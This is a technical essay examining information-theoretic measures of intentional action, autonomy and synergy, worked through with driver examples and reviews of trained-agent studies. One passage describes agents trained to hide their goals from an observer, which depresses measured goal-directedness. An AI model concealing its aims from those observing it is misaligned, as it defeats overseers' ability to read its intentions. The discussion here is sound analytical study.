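This value is positive if the event made the action more likely and negative if it made the action less likely. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) calls the event misinformative when the value is negative, because an observer who saw the event would have thought the action less likely, but it happened anyway.

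Suppose a driver turns left at a junction on half of all days, but on only a quarter of the days when a bakery to the right has its sign out. If the driver turns left on a day with the sign out, the local value is log₂(0.25/0.5), or −1 bit. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* interprets such values as differences in code length. Here, "left" takes 1 bit in the best code for the driver's turns in general and 2 bits in the best code for days with the sign out.

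Pandžić and colleagues add up the negative values and reverse the sign:

control(a) = −Σ i(a; e), summed over events e for which p(a | e) < p(a)

Driving past the bakery therefore contributes 1 bit of control. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts themselves use the example of a $20 bill that someone notices on the way to work and might stop to pick up.

The sum doesn't include the goal, so it can't distinguish resisting a distraction from giving in to one. If the sign is out on half of all days, the driver must turn right on a quarter of the days without it for left turns to make up half of the total. A right turn on a day without the sign also contributes 1 bit, although the driver has gone to the bakery unprompted.

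Mistakes also raise the score. For the driver who follows a fair coin on nine tosses in ten, an action that goes against the coin has a probability of 0.1 given the coin and 0.5 without it. Each such lapse adds 2.32 bits, so by this measure it shows more control than driving past the bakery.

The sum also counts overlapping cues separately. If a navigation app announces the bakery whenever the sign is out, the sign and the announcement contribute 1 bit each, though there is only one temptation. The total grows with the number of events, so comparing two agents requires records of similar length and detail.

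### Memory

What Pandžić and colleagues call memory is action memory. Written out in its standard form, it is

I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ) = Σ p(a₁,…,aₜ₊₁) log₂ [ p(a₁,…,aₜ₊₁) / ( p(a₁,…,aₜ) p(aₜ₊₁) ) ]

The paper prints this formula without the factor p(a₁,…,aₜ₊₁) before the logarithm, which weights rare and common sequences equally. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes the measure as mutual information, but it matters to anyone who programs the formula as printed. Suppose a driver makes two turns, left and right are equally common at each, and the second turn repeats the first on nine days in ten. The standard formula gives 0.53 bits, but the printed one gives −2.95, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative.

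Pandžić and colleagues use memory as their central measure and as a proxy for goal-directedness. They want this measure to reflect prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, and they also use it to bring commitment into their account.

However, past actions are an imperfect guide to prospective memory. If someone asks the driver at breakfast to pick up toilet paper, the turn towards the shop that evening depends on the request rather than on anything the driver did earlier. Suppose such requests come on half of all days, and that on those days the driver takes a different exit at a roundabout and later turns left at the church instead of right. The exit then gives 1 bit of information about the later turn. If the driver takes the same exit every day, the exit gives no information about the turn, even though the driver remembers the errand for just as long.

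Pandžić and colleagues connect memory with a 2014 result by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, who found that lower entropy is associated with more intention. This result can hold alongside the expectation of high conflict, despite the apparent contradiction, because conflict is the uncertainty that remains once current events are known, and action memory is the uncertainty that past actions remove. A driver whose turns follow from earlier turns, and hardly at all from the traffic, would score high on both conflict and action memory.

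### Endogeny and complexity

Past actions can also predict the next one merely because the surroundings are regular. Pandžić and colleagues therefore add a condition they call endogeny, meaning that the action comes from the agent:

I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ(i) | Aₜ) ≈ 0, for every event i at every step t

The endogeny condition requires that, once the observer knows the agent's previous action, no single event in the environment helps much in predicting its next action. The idea comes from *Autonomy* (2008), in which Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measuring a system's autonomy by how much its present state helps predict its next state, given the history of the environment. The endogeny condition reverses the roles by taking the agent's last action as given and testing what each environmental event adds.

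Taken literally, the condition is very strict. A driver who stops at red lights violates it, even after planning the trip carefully, because the light alone predicts the stop. A tester would have to decide how far above zero the value may go, or exclude such events.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* criticises neuroscientific models for defining voluntary action as "internally generated", since this only describes what a voluntary action is not. The endogeny condition has the same weakness, and the complexity measure is meant to supply the positive half. Complexity is the synergistic information that events give about the next action:

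S = I(Aₜ₊₁; E₁:ₜ) − I∪(Aₜ₊₁; E₁:ₜ)

Here I∪ is the union information, which is the information the events give individually, counting anything they share only once. For the driver who compares two fair coins before turning, S is 1 bit, because the coins predict the turn only when taken together. The driver also meets the endogeny condition.

Pandžić and colleagues take this measure from Virgil Griffith and Christof Koch's *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), which acknowledges that union information (I∪) has no established measure. A different definition of I∪ would give a different score for the same record.

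The proposal identifies intentional action by a pattern across all five scores: conflict is relatively high, several events were misinformative, past actions predict the next one, and the events predict it together but not individually. No one score is enough. But the paper sets no thresholds and gives no rule for combining the scores, so it doesn't settle which of two drives is more intentional if one has more memory and the other more synergy.

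### What is supposed to separate habits from plans

Pandžić and colleagues require intention to show high action memory even when environment coupling is low. They say habits need high coupling because the agent's surroundings trigger them. But high coupling alone doesn't distinguish habits from planning, because a planner also responds to its surroundings. In a footnote, they add that a habit's coupling is mostly redundant, with less synergy than in goal-directed action. For example, any one of several cues should be enough to predict a driver's habitual turn, while predicting a planned turn should require combining the cues.

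Coupling is closely tied to the measure of conflict. By the definition of mutual information,

H(Aₜ₊₁) = H(Aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) + I(Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ)

so conflict and coupling add up to the entropy of the action. At a junction where the driver takes two exits equally often, they add up to 1 bit, and a habit with 0.8 bits of coupling has 0.2 bits of conflict.

This limits planners too. The synergy of the latest events is part of the coupling, so it can't exceed the coupling. The driver who compares two coins has 1 bit of synergy, 1 bit of coupling and no conflict, which poorly matches the profile of intentional action. To have strong synergy with low coupling, an agent also has to draw on earlier events, for example by combining this morning's request for toilet paper with whether the shop is open now. The proposal therefore works better for plans that draw on earlier events than for plans based only on what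 the agent can see now.

In the footnote, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts call their view of habits "standard, but contested" and support it with a sentence from Gardner, Arden and colleagues (2021), in *Developing habit-based health behaviour change interventions*. That sentence describes how researchers tend to use the words "context", for a real-world setting with many cues, and "cue", for one specific stimulus within the setting. For someone who snacks in front of the television, home is the context and watching television is the cue. This distinction doesn't establish that habits depend on redundant information, and in their next paragraph Gardner and colleagues call the attempt to separate cues from contexts problematic.

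One of their reasons does support the footnote. Cues often can't be separated, since arriving at work means being in a certain place at a certain time with colleagues present. If any of these predicts what a person does next, the information is redundant, as Pandžić and colleagues expect.

The other reason is that a habit can involve synergy. A smoker's habit may need both a break and a colleague to share it with. Suppose breaks and colleagues turn up independently, each half the time, and the person smokes exactly when both are present. Each cue alone then gives 0.31 bits about whether the person smokes, and the two together give 0.81. The union information can't exceed the sum of the separate amounts, 0.62 bits, so at least 0.19 bits, nearly a quarter of the coupling, must be synergistic. The behaviour is still a habit by Gardner and colleagues' description.

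Gardner and colleagues also describe habits in which finishing one step cues the next, as when changing into running clothes leads to leaving the house. Past actions predict the next action well in such a sequence, so high action memory isn't unique to intention either.

### The predicted scores

Pandžić and colleagues predict how four kinds of artificial agent would score on simple tasks:

| Measure | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
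|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Endogeny | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts have not yet tested any of this empirically, which they acknowledge is an obvious criticism. They plan to compute the measures in controlled artificial environments and to add distracting events to see how well agents resist them. They also want to score standard systems from artificial life research, such as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple local rules.

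The prediction that a random agent has low endogeny doesn't follow from the formula. If an agent acts at random, no event gives any information about its next action, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Under the formula, a value of zero indicates endogeny, so the random agent should score high. The low rating makes sense only if endogeny means more than the formula measures, such as action that originates in the agent's own aims.

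People making free choices in the laboratory might also score like the random agent. In the key-press experiment, they pressed the two keys almost equally often and had no events to guide their choice of key. Krieghoff and colleagues note that people can't produce random sequences, so each press probably depended on earlier ones, but perhaps not much. If so, the test would give a low score to the behaviour on which neuroscientists based their picture of intentional action.

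Pandžić and colleagues don't label any of the four agents as habitual. The reflex agent is closest to a stimulus–response link, and the model-free agent is closest to a habit built on stored values. The choice between them makes a large difference, because the reflex agent scores low on every measure and the model-free agent scores in the middle. If the model-free agent represents habit, the test has to separate medium scores from high ones, which is difficult without thresholds. Conflict doesn't distinguish the model-free agent from the model-based agent, because it is predicted to be medium for both.

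### Where the agent ends

All five measures assume that the tester has already sorted the record into actions, which belong to the agent, and events, which belong to the environment. Pandžić and colleagues concede that they don't know how to do this and use the distinction as a heuristic. *Autonomy* had already described the same difficulty and said that it could offer no general method for drawing the line.

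The scores can depend heavily on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a driver always follows a navigation app's instructions and takes each of two exits equally often. If the app belongs to the environment, its instructions predict every turn, so coupling is 1 bit, conflict is zero and the driver looks like a reflex agent. If the driver and the app together count as the agent, the instructions are no longer events. If nothing else in the environment predicts the turns, coupling then falls to zero and conflict rises to 1 bit, which puts the same drive at the opposite end of the scale.

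Agents also change their environments. A driver who turns into a side street meets different traffic, which then affects the next turn. *Autonomy* points out that when a system and its environment influence each other, correlations alone leave it unclear which one caused them. Knowing how the two interact can remove the ambiguity, but not where they act synergistically, because then neither is responsible alone. This complicates a test that treats synergy as a mark of intention.

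One response is to find the boundary from the data. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, look for groupings of variables that carry information from their past into their future, and treat those as individuals. Pandžić and colleagues consider this work among the closest to their own. But using it to prepare a record for their test would be risky, because a boundary chosen for preserving information over time is likely to favour agents with high action memory, and the tester would partly count the same evidence twice.

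*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) develops a related approach that uses interventions. It starts from the idea that two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart. Disturbing one copy, however, changes only that copy's future. Similarly, a tester could change the app's route and see whether the driver follows the new instructions or keeps to the old road.

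## Separating the agent's continuity from regularities in its environment

Action memory can be equally high whether the agent carries something forward, such as a plan, or the environment stays much the same from one step to the next. The endogeny measure of Pandžić and colleagues checks for this only through single events. A more direct check is to hold the environment fixed and measure how much past actions still help predict the next one.

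Suppose the driver comes to a fork every evening where an electronic sign directs traffic left or right. The sign keeps the previous evening's direction with probability 0.9, and over a long record it points each way equally often. The driver always obeys it. Tonight's turn therefore matches last night's on nine evenings in ten, and action memory is

I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

where 0.469 bits is the entropy of a choice with odds of nine to one. Turns from before last night add nothing, because last night's turn already shows where the sign stood then. If the tester also knows where the sign points tonight, the turn is certain and past turns have nothing left to explain:

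I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | Eₜ) = 0

All 0.531 bits of the driver's action memory came from the sign. The endogeny measure also distinguishes this driver from an intentional agent, since it gives 0.469 bits and intentional action should give about zero, but it works less well in steadier surroundings. If the sign changed only one evening in a hundred, action memory would rise to 0.919 bits and the endogeny measure would fall to 0.081, which a lenient tester might accept as close enough to zero.

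### How much of the environment to hold fixed

Conditioning on the current event is enough only if the agent responds to current events. Suppose the driver hears about the sign a day late and always follows last night's direction. Knowing tonight's sign leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the turn, and knowing the driver's last turn as well reduces this to 0.258. So 0.211 bits of action memory remain after conditioning on tonight's sign, even though the driver is only copying a sign. They disappear when the tester also conditions on last night's sign.

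Conditioning on a longer history removes more false signals, but it can also remove evidence of genuine memory. The driver who was asked at breakfast to buy toilet paper took a different exit at the roundabout and later turned left at the church. If the tester conditions on a record that includes the request, the request predicts the turn at the church and the exit adds no information. Yet the driver remembered the errand all day, and such memory is a large part of following a plan.

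Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compares measures of autonomy on small artificial agents and asks whether memory of the environment should count towards autonomy. For some agents, the answer determines the whole score. If the events an agent has encountered fully determine its actions, conditioning on all those events leaves zero bits, however elaborate its planning. A tester looking for plans would do better to report the score for several lengths of history. If the score dropped sharply when the history was extended to include a particular period, such as that morning, this would at least show when the agent acquired the information it was remembering.

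### A planner with one goal

Suppose that at every junction the driver works out the fastest way home from the current location and traffic. This is planning by any account, since the driver predicts where each road leads and compares the results. But if the state Sₜ contains the location and the traffic, the policy is Markov, so past actions add nothing once the state is known:

I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | Sₜ) = H(Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, A₁:ₜ) = 0

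The same is true of a driver with a fixed response stored for each junction, so finding no action memory after conditioning on the state isn't evidence against planning. This also affects how to interpret Pandžić and colleagues' prediction that model-based agents will show high action memory on simple tasks. If such a task has one goal and a fully visible state, and the policy is Markov, any action memory must come from regularities in the states the agent passes through. The planner may create some of those regularities by choosing where to go, but once the state is known, its past actions don't help predict its next one.

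A positive value means the policy isn't Markov in the state the tester recorded. Either the agent uses something from its past, or the tester left something out of the state.

### A goal that lasts for an episode

The tester usually has to leave the goal out of the analysis. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a set-up in which a goal G is drawn at random at the start of each episode. One agent knows the goal and acts on it, and a second has to infer it by watching. The first agent's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, so it keeps no memory of its own actions. Its past actions still help the observer predict what it will do next, because they are evidence about the goal.

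The chain rule sets a limit on how much past actions can add. It expands the information that past actions and the goal together give about the next action in two ways:

I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ, G | Sₜ) = I(Aₜ₊₁; G | Sₜ) + I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | G, Sₜ)

I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ, G | Sₜ) = I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | Sₜ) + I(Aₜ₊₁; G | A₁:ₜ, Sₜ)

In the first line, the last term is zero because the policy is Markov once the goal is known. In the second line, the last term can't be negative. Therefore

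I(Aₜ₊₁; A₁:ₜ | Sₜ) ≤ I(Aₜ₊₁; G | Sₜ)

The right-hand side is the goal information, which can itself serve as a test when the tester knows the goals. The difference between the two sides is the extra information the goal would give someone who had already seen the past actions.

Imagine a row of similar forks where both exits lead on to the next fork, so the driver's location gives nothing away. On each trip the driver has either a left goal or a right goal, equally often, and at every fork takes the matching exit with probability 0.9. The goal information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Two successive turns agree if both match the goal or neither does, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. One past turn therefore gives 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits about the next. More turns reveal the goal more reliably:

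| Past turns known | Information about the next turn (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.411 |
| 3 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 0.513 |
| Very many | approaches 0.531 |

After a long history, the observer practically knows the goal, and the only uncertainty left is whether the next turn will go against it, as one turn in ten does.

Estimating these figures requires a record of many trips with different goals. Within one left-goal trip, the driver turns left nine times in ten, and each turn is independent of the last. A tester who estimated the probabilities from that trip alone would find an action memory of zero. The tester would also find zero for a commuter who always wants to go home, as long as the state captures everything else that affects the commuter's actions.

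The agent's location can also reveal its goal. If the left exit led to a separate road, the driver's position would reveal the goal after one fork, and the earlier turn would add little information. Strouse and colleagues measure this with I(S;G), the mutual information between state and goal. On a road the driver uses only when heading for the shop, the tester learns nothing new from knowing the goal, so both sides of the inequality are zero there, even though the driver planned the route.

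An agent can also hide its goal on purpose. Strouse and colleagues trained agents to pursue their goals while revealing less about them, which left a competing agent with less reward in two simple games. If the training lowers the goal information of each action, the bound means that past actions can predict less of the next one. An agent that hides its goal could therefore score lower on action memory without being less goal-directed.

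### Causes missing from the record

The driver who obeys the sign and the driver with a left or right goal can both reach 0.531 bits. Conditioning on the sign tells them apart, but only if the tester has recorded it. Suppose instead that a passenger picks left or right at the start of each trip and the driver takes that side at nine forks in ten. If the record leaves out the passenger, it looks exactly like the record of the driver with a goal and gives the same figures in the table. The instruction and the goal are each a common cause of all the turns on a trip. They differ in whether they lie inside the agent, which a list of turns doesn't show.

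The missing cause may be something unlike an instruction, such as the driver's identity. Suppose the tester pools the trips of two commuters who share a car. One habitually turns left at nine forks in ten, and the other turns right just as often. If the tester doesn't know who was driving, past turns indicate it, and the table is the same as before. The score comes from two opposite habits, and neither commuter has a goal that changes from trip to trip. Recording the driver's name would reduce the action memory to zero.

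Conditioning on an inaccurate record of a cause removes only part of that cause's contribution to the measured action memory. If the tester misreads the electronic sign one evening in ten and conditions on that reading, 0.211 bits of action memory remain, by the same calculation as for the driver who was a day late. A tester who finds a small positive score after conditioning should first check how accurately the record matches the relevant events.

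*Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (2012) sets a sensible standard for data on several interacting processes. A causal measure should be zero unless two parts of the data at different times remain dependent after conditioning on everything else in the process. It should also give the strength of the link between two processes separately from the influence of a third that drives both. But a tester can apply this standard only to the recorded processes, which don't include the passenger.

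### Which way the influence runs

Conditioning on the environment can give the wrong answer when the agent influences the environment. Suppose the driver repeats last night's turn nine times in ten, with no sign to follow, and a roadside display shows which way the driver last went. The driver never looks at it. Action memory is again 0.531 bits, and this time the continuity is the driver's own. But the display contains last night's turn, so conditioning on it reduces the score to zero.

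Bertschinger and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in *Autonomy*. Let Xₜ be the agent's internal state at step t. If the environment drives the agent, they condition on the environment's recent history:

conditioned autonomy = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

If the agent controls its environment, they leave the environment out:

plain autonomy = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ)

They recommend the conditioned measure when the agent has no influence on the environment and the two don't act synergistically. The plain measure suits an agent with full control of its environment. Most agents fall in between, such as a driver who both reacts to traffic and adds to it. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) offers a regression-based version that measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future when external variables are already taken into account. Regression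 makes the probabilities easier to estimate, but the tester still has to decide which variables are external.

Informational closure is a different property. It concerns the information that flows from the environment into the agent:

flow = I(Xₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Xₜ)

An agent is closed when this flow is zero, meaning that knowing the environment's state doesn't improve predictions made from the agent's own state. Krakauer and colleagues note that closure doesn't require causal independence. A driver who knew a traffic light's exact timing could be closed with respect to it while still stopping at every red. *Community First Theory* reports a similar result in single-celled *Tetrahymena*. In the middle phase of the colony's growth, 27% of cells had effectively self-determined futures, although they remained correlated with their siblings.

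A rock is closed too, since it doesn't respond to the traffic light. To exclude such trivial cases, researchers use non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), which is the information the environment gives about the agent's next state, minus the information flow. Applying the chain rule in both orders shows that NTIC equals plain autonomy minus conditioned autonomy.

The table shows these measures for the drivers, conditioning only on the latest event. An outside observer can't see internal states, so the last turn stands in for Xₜ. The driver in the bottom row repeats the last turn on dry evenings and reverses it on wet ones. Rain falls at random on half of the evenings.

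| Driver | Plain autonomy | Conditioned autonomy | Flow from the environment | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a persistent sign | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Repeats own turns, which a display shows | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Follows a hidden goal, unrelated events | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats when dry, reverses when wet | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The top two drivers have the same scores on both autonomy measures and on NTIC, and only the flow distinguishes them. Albantakis warns that a high NTIC doesn't guarantee a low flow, and the driver who obeys the sign is an example. This driver has an NTIC of 0.531 bits but models nothing, even though researchers interpret NTIC as the extent to which an agent models its environment.

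The driver with a hidden goal also shows that measuring actions instead of internal states underestimates the agent's continuity. The goal stays the same throughout a trip, so one full bit persists inside the driver. But the last turn gives only 0.320 bits of information about the next turn, and even a long series of past turns gives no more than 0.531 bits.

Direction can sometimes be recovered from the record. Abel (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, builds on directed information, which splits the information shared by two sequences according to which way it runs. The part that runs from the environment to the agent is

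Σ I(E₁:ₜ; Aₜ₊₁ | A₁:ₜ)

summed over the steps. It counts what events add about each action after past actions have been taken into account. The part that runs the other way has actions and events exchanged. By what Abel calls a conservation law, which goes back to a 2005 result by Massey and Massey, the two parts add up to the total mutual information between the sequences, with a small adjustment for who moves first.

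For the driver who obeys the sign, directed information over a long record is about 0.469 bits per step from the environment to the driver and zero in the other direction. For the driver with the display, these values are reversed. Directed information therefore distinguishes two drivers that the autonomy measures cannot tell apart. Abel describes it as close to causality but less powerful than a full causal account, and an unrecorded passenger would still mislead the tester.

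Changing which variables count as part of the agent can also inflate the scores. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither autonomy measure can fall when the tester moves a variable, such as the passenger's instruction, from the environment into the agent.

### When conditioning adds information

In the bottom row of the table, conditioning raises the score from zero to 1 bit. Neither the last turn nor the weather alone predicts the next turn, but together they determine it. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) use partial information decomposition to show how this happens in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*. Both autonomy measures include the information that only the agent's past provides. The plain measure adds the information that the past and the environment share, while the conditioned measure adds their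 synergy, which is the information available only from the two together.

For the wet-and-dry driver, the extra bit reflects real memory, because the driver uses the last turn to choose the next one. But a driver who ignores the last turn can produce the same record. Suppose a navigation app picks left or right by a fair coin each evening and the driver obeys. In place of the app's pick, the record contains a notice showing whether that pick matches the driver's last turn ("same as last night") or differs from it ("change of route"). The notice and the last turn together determine tonight's turn, but neither predicts it alone. Conditioning on the notice therefore gives 1 bit of action memory, although this driver never considers last night's turn. Conditioning on the app's pick would give zero.

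Adding more events to the record is therefore not always cautious. It can remove the effect of a common cause, but it can also create a dependence that wasn't in the driver's behaviour. If the records show the same pattern, no calculation can distinguish the wet-and-dry driver from the one with the app. An intervention can, as Albantakis notes for ambiguities in two-way interactions generally. If the tester blocks a road one evening and forces an unusual turn, the wet-and-dry driver's next turn changes. The driver with the app still follows the app's coin toss, and only the wording of the notice changes.

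Ingel and colleagues suggest, without treating the question as settled, that the agent's unique information may be a better measure of autonomy than the conditioned measure because it excludes synergy. Excluding synergy would keep the notice from misleading the tester, but it would also miss the wet-and-dry driver's real dependence on the past.

### What happened in trained agents

In 2022, four years before Pandžić and colleagues made their proposal, Ingel and colleagues tracked these measures in artificial agents during training. One agent collected food on a 5-by-5 grid. Food appeared in the corners and could vanish before the agent arrived. The agent gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. Ingel and colleagues defined the agent's internal state as the corner or corners it was heading for, which is close to defining it as the agent's current aim.

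During training, the information shared between the agent's state and the food's location rose, and so did NTIC. According to the paper's results section, both autonomy measures fell because good policies leave less freedom than bad ones. The discussion section instead describes a rise through most of training followed by a fall at the end. Starting positions also affected the values considerably during the first half of training, so the grid doesn't support a general rule about how autonomy changes with learning.

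The end of training is easier to interpret. When food vanished with a probability of only 0.04 per step, the best policy was always to go after it, and the unique information in the agent's state ended at zero. By then the agent was as good as possible at getting food, and its destination followed from where the food was, so its earlier destination added no information. The result for Markov policies would lead us to expect this from a competent agent with one goal and a visible world.

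In the other task, an agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, 2, 1, 1, by choosing the matching action at each step. Each pass through the pattern was either fully visible or fully hidden. The experimenters used 11 hiding probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 networks at each. Every network had a memory, whose contents served as the agent's internal state. An agent that always chose 1 would be right on two thirds of the steps, but doing better during hidden passes required keeping track of the pattern.

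In the training run shown in detail, with the pattern hidden 90% of the time, success rose from about two thirds to nearly perfect. NTIC and the information shared between memory and environment rose with it. Across all the networks, shared information correlated more strongly with success when the pattern was hidden more often.

At the end of training, conditioned autonomy made up a small part of the information about the next memory state when the pattern was hidden half the time or less, and most of it when the pattern was hidden more often. Its share grew even though its absolute amount fell, because the total fell faster. A tester comparing these agents would therefore get opposite rankings from bits and from percentages.

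To test robustness, Ingel and colleagues replaced the visible symbol with the wrong one 20% of the time. An agent that relied on its memory should cope better with this noise than one that copied what it saw. Unique information in the memory, measured without noise, correlated with success under noise, and more strongly when the pattern had been hidden more often. This is some evidence that the measure captures reliance on memory. But the comparison pools networks from all stages of training, so training may have caused the correlation by improving both memory and performance.

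Changing the pattern to 2, 2, 2 produced no useful relationship with the measures. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they couldn't. Their behaviour in the hidden passes closely resembled an action routine.

The task also shows why a tester should condition on what the agent could observe. If an agent reproduces the hidden pattern perfectly and the tester conditions on the true position in the pattern, the next action is certain and past actions add no information. If the tester conditions instead on the blank screen the agent saw, a long enough series of past actions gives 0.918 bits about the next action, which is the full entropy of an action that equals 1 two-thirds of the time. Ingel and colleagues conditioned on the true position, but they were tracking the network's memory, which can vary even when the next action doesn't. An observer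 who conditioned the same way but had only the actions would have missed the agent's memory completely. Albantakis avoids this problem by using the agent's sensors in place of the environment.

### Later measurements

More recent studies have applied related measures to harder tasks, though for other purposes. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, measure how much of the uncertainty in an interaction becomes predictability shared by agent and environment. The measure can't exceed 0.5, and 21 trained agents scored around 0.33. Monitoring it detected 89.3% of the times the coupling between agent and environment deteriorated, while monitoring reward detected 44.0%. The measure is therefore useful for noticing that an interaction has changed, but a single figure doesn't show whether the shared predictability came from the agent or the environment.

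Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, measured causal emergence in the internal activity of agents in six environments, from balancing a pole to a survival game. Causal emergence is the information that a system as a whole gives about its future beyond what its parts give. They used two training methods and two kinds of network, with ten runs of each combination. Causal emergence early in training predicted the final reward better than standard measures of the networks' activity did.

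Pigozzi and Levin calculated causal emergence from internal activity alone, without conditioning on the environment. Half of their agents used a network with no memory, which computes its internal activity at each step from only the current state. Any continuity in those agents has to pass through the world, including the parts the agent has just moved.

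## Redundant and synergistic information about the next action

Environment coupling measures how well events predict the next action, but it doesn't show how the events combine. Suppose two drivers come to a fork every evening, and each turns left half the time. One follows a road sign and a navigation app, which always agree. The other looks at a red lamp and a green lamp, each lit independently on half of all evenings, and turns left if both are lit or both are dark. Events predict both drivers' turns perfectly, so coupling is 1 bit in each case. But an observer who sees only the sign can predict the first driver's turn with certainty, while an observer who sees only the red lamp has to guess the second driver's.

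Pandžić and colleagues rely on this difference when they expect a habit's coupling to be mostly redundant and goal-directed action to have more synergy. Testing this requires separating the redundant and synergistic parts of the coupling.

### Dividing the information from two cues

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate redundant from synergistic information. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the difference with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, either one is enough, and the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, both are needed to read the message, and the information is synergistic.

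Let A be the next action and C₁ and C₂ two cues. R is the redundant information about the action, U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each cue, and S is the synergistic information. Three equations connect them to ordinary mutual information:

I(A; C₁,C₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(A; C₁) = R + U₁

I(A; C₂) = R + U₂

The tester can calculate everything on the left from the probabilities. That leaves four unknowns in three equations, so one part needs a definition of its own. Once the tester has a value for R, for example, the equations give the synergy:

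S = I(A; C₁,C₂) − I(A; C₁) − I(A; C₂) + R

If a different definition makes R larger by 0.1 bits, S also grows by 0.1, both unique parts shrink by 0.1, and the equations still hold. Shannon's theory contains no quantity that determines R. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed definitions since 2010 and report no consensus on which is best.

Conditional mutual information doesn't help either, because I(A;C₂|C₁) equals U₂ + S, which mixes unique information with synergy.

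### Three drivers

The equations are sometimes enough to determine every part. For the driver with the sign and the app, each cue alone gives 1 bit, and the two together also give 1 bit. Neither cue adds anything to the other, so U₁ + S and U₂ + S are both zero. As long as no part can be negative, U₁, U₂ and S are each zero, and the whole bit is redundant.

For the driver with the lamps, each cue alone gives zero bits, so R + U₁ and R + U₂ are both zero, which leaves S = 1 bit. Again, this holds for any definition that doesn't allow negative parts.

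Now take a driver who stops at a bakery only when its sign is out and a parking space is free. Each happens on half of all evenings, independently, so the driver stops on one evening in four. These are the same probabilities as for the smoker who needed both a break and a colleague, so each cue alone again gives 0.311 bits and the two together give 0.811. The equations then give

S = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + R = 0.189 + R

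R can't be negative, and it can't exceed the 0.311 bits that each cue provides alone. So the synergy is between 0.189 and 0.5 bits, and the equations don't narrow this range further.

### The whole minus the union

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* narrows this range to a single value by defining the union information, which is what the cues provide individually, with any overlap counted once. Griffith and Koch's idea is to keep each cue's own relation to the action and discard everything about how the cues go together. The calculation has four steps:

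1. Calculate the information that all the cues together give about the action.
2. Consider every imaginary record in which each cue, taken alone, has the same relation to the action as in the real one.
3. Find the imaginary record in which the cues together predict the action worst. The information they give there is the union information.
4. Subtract the union information from the total. The remainder is the synergy.

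The third step chooses the worst predictor because an imaginary record may contain accidental synergy of its own, and this choice removes as much of it as possible.

Twelve typical evenings at the bakery illustrate this. The last column rearranges the evenings, but the driver still stops just as often when the sign is out and just as often when a space is free.

| Sign out | Space free | Driver stops | Real evenings | Rearranged evenings |
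|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 3 | 6 |

In both columns the sign is out on six evenings, and the driver stops on three of them. The same holds for the parking space. But in the rearranged record the two cues always agree, so someone who knows the sign learns nothing more from the space, and the two cues together give 0.311 bits. No imaginary record can give less, because the sign alone must still give that much. The union information is therefore 0.311 bits, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

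Griffith and Koch had no exact method for finding the worst record, so they could only narrow the synergy in this example to between 0.270 and 0.5 bits. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, report that Artemy Kolchinsky later found a way to compute it, and they list the value as 0.5 bits in their comparison of measures.

The remaining 0.311 bits are redundant, even though the sign and the parking space are independent, because the absence of either cue leads an observer to conclude that the driver won't stop. Someone betting on whether the driver will stop would do equally well with either cue, so under this measure neither has unique information. Critics whom Liardi and colleagues cite think this approach overestimates redundancy by creating correlations between the sources. In the rearranged evenings, for example, cues that were independent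 now coincide every time. By the equation for S, overestimating R also overestimates synergy by the same amount.

Other measures give lower values for the same driver. Gomes and Figueiredo calculate their own version of union information from a hypothetical record in which the cues are independent given the action. In 2020, Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed another measure, based on information that reveals nothing about any single cue.

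| Measure | Synergy at the bakery (bits) | Share of coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Total minus the sum of the single cues | 0.189 | 23% |
| Gomes and Figueiredo | 0.270 | 33% |
| Rosas and colleagues | 0.311 | 38% |
| Griffith and Koch | 0.5 | 62% |

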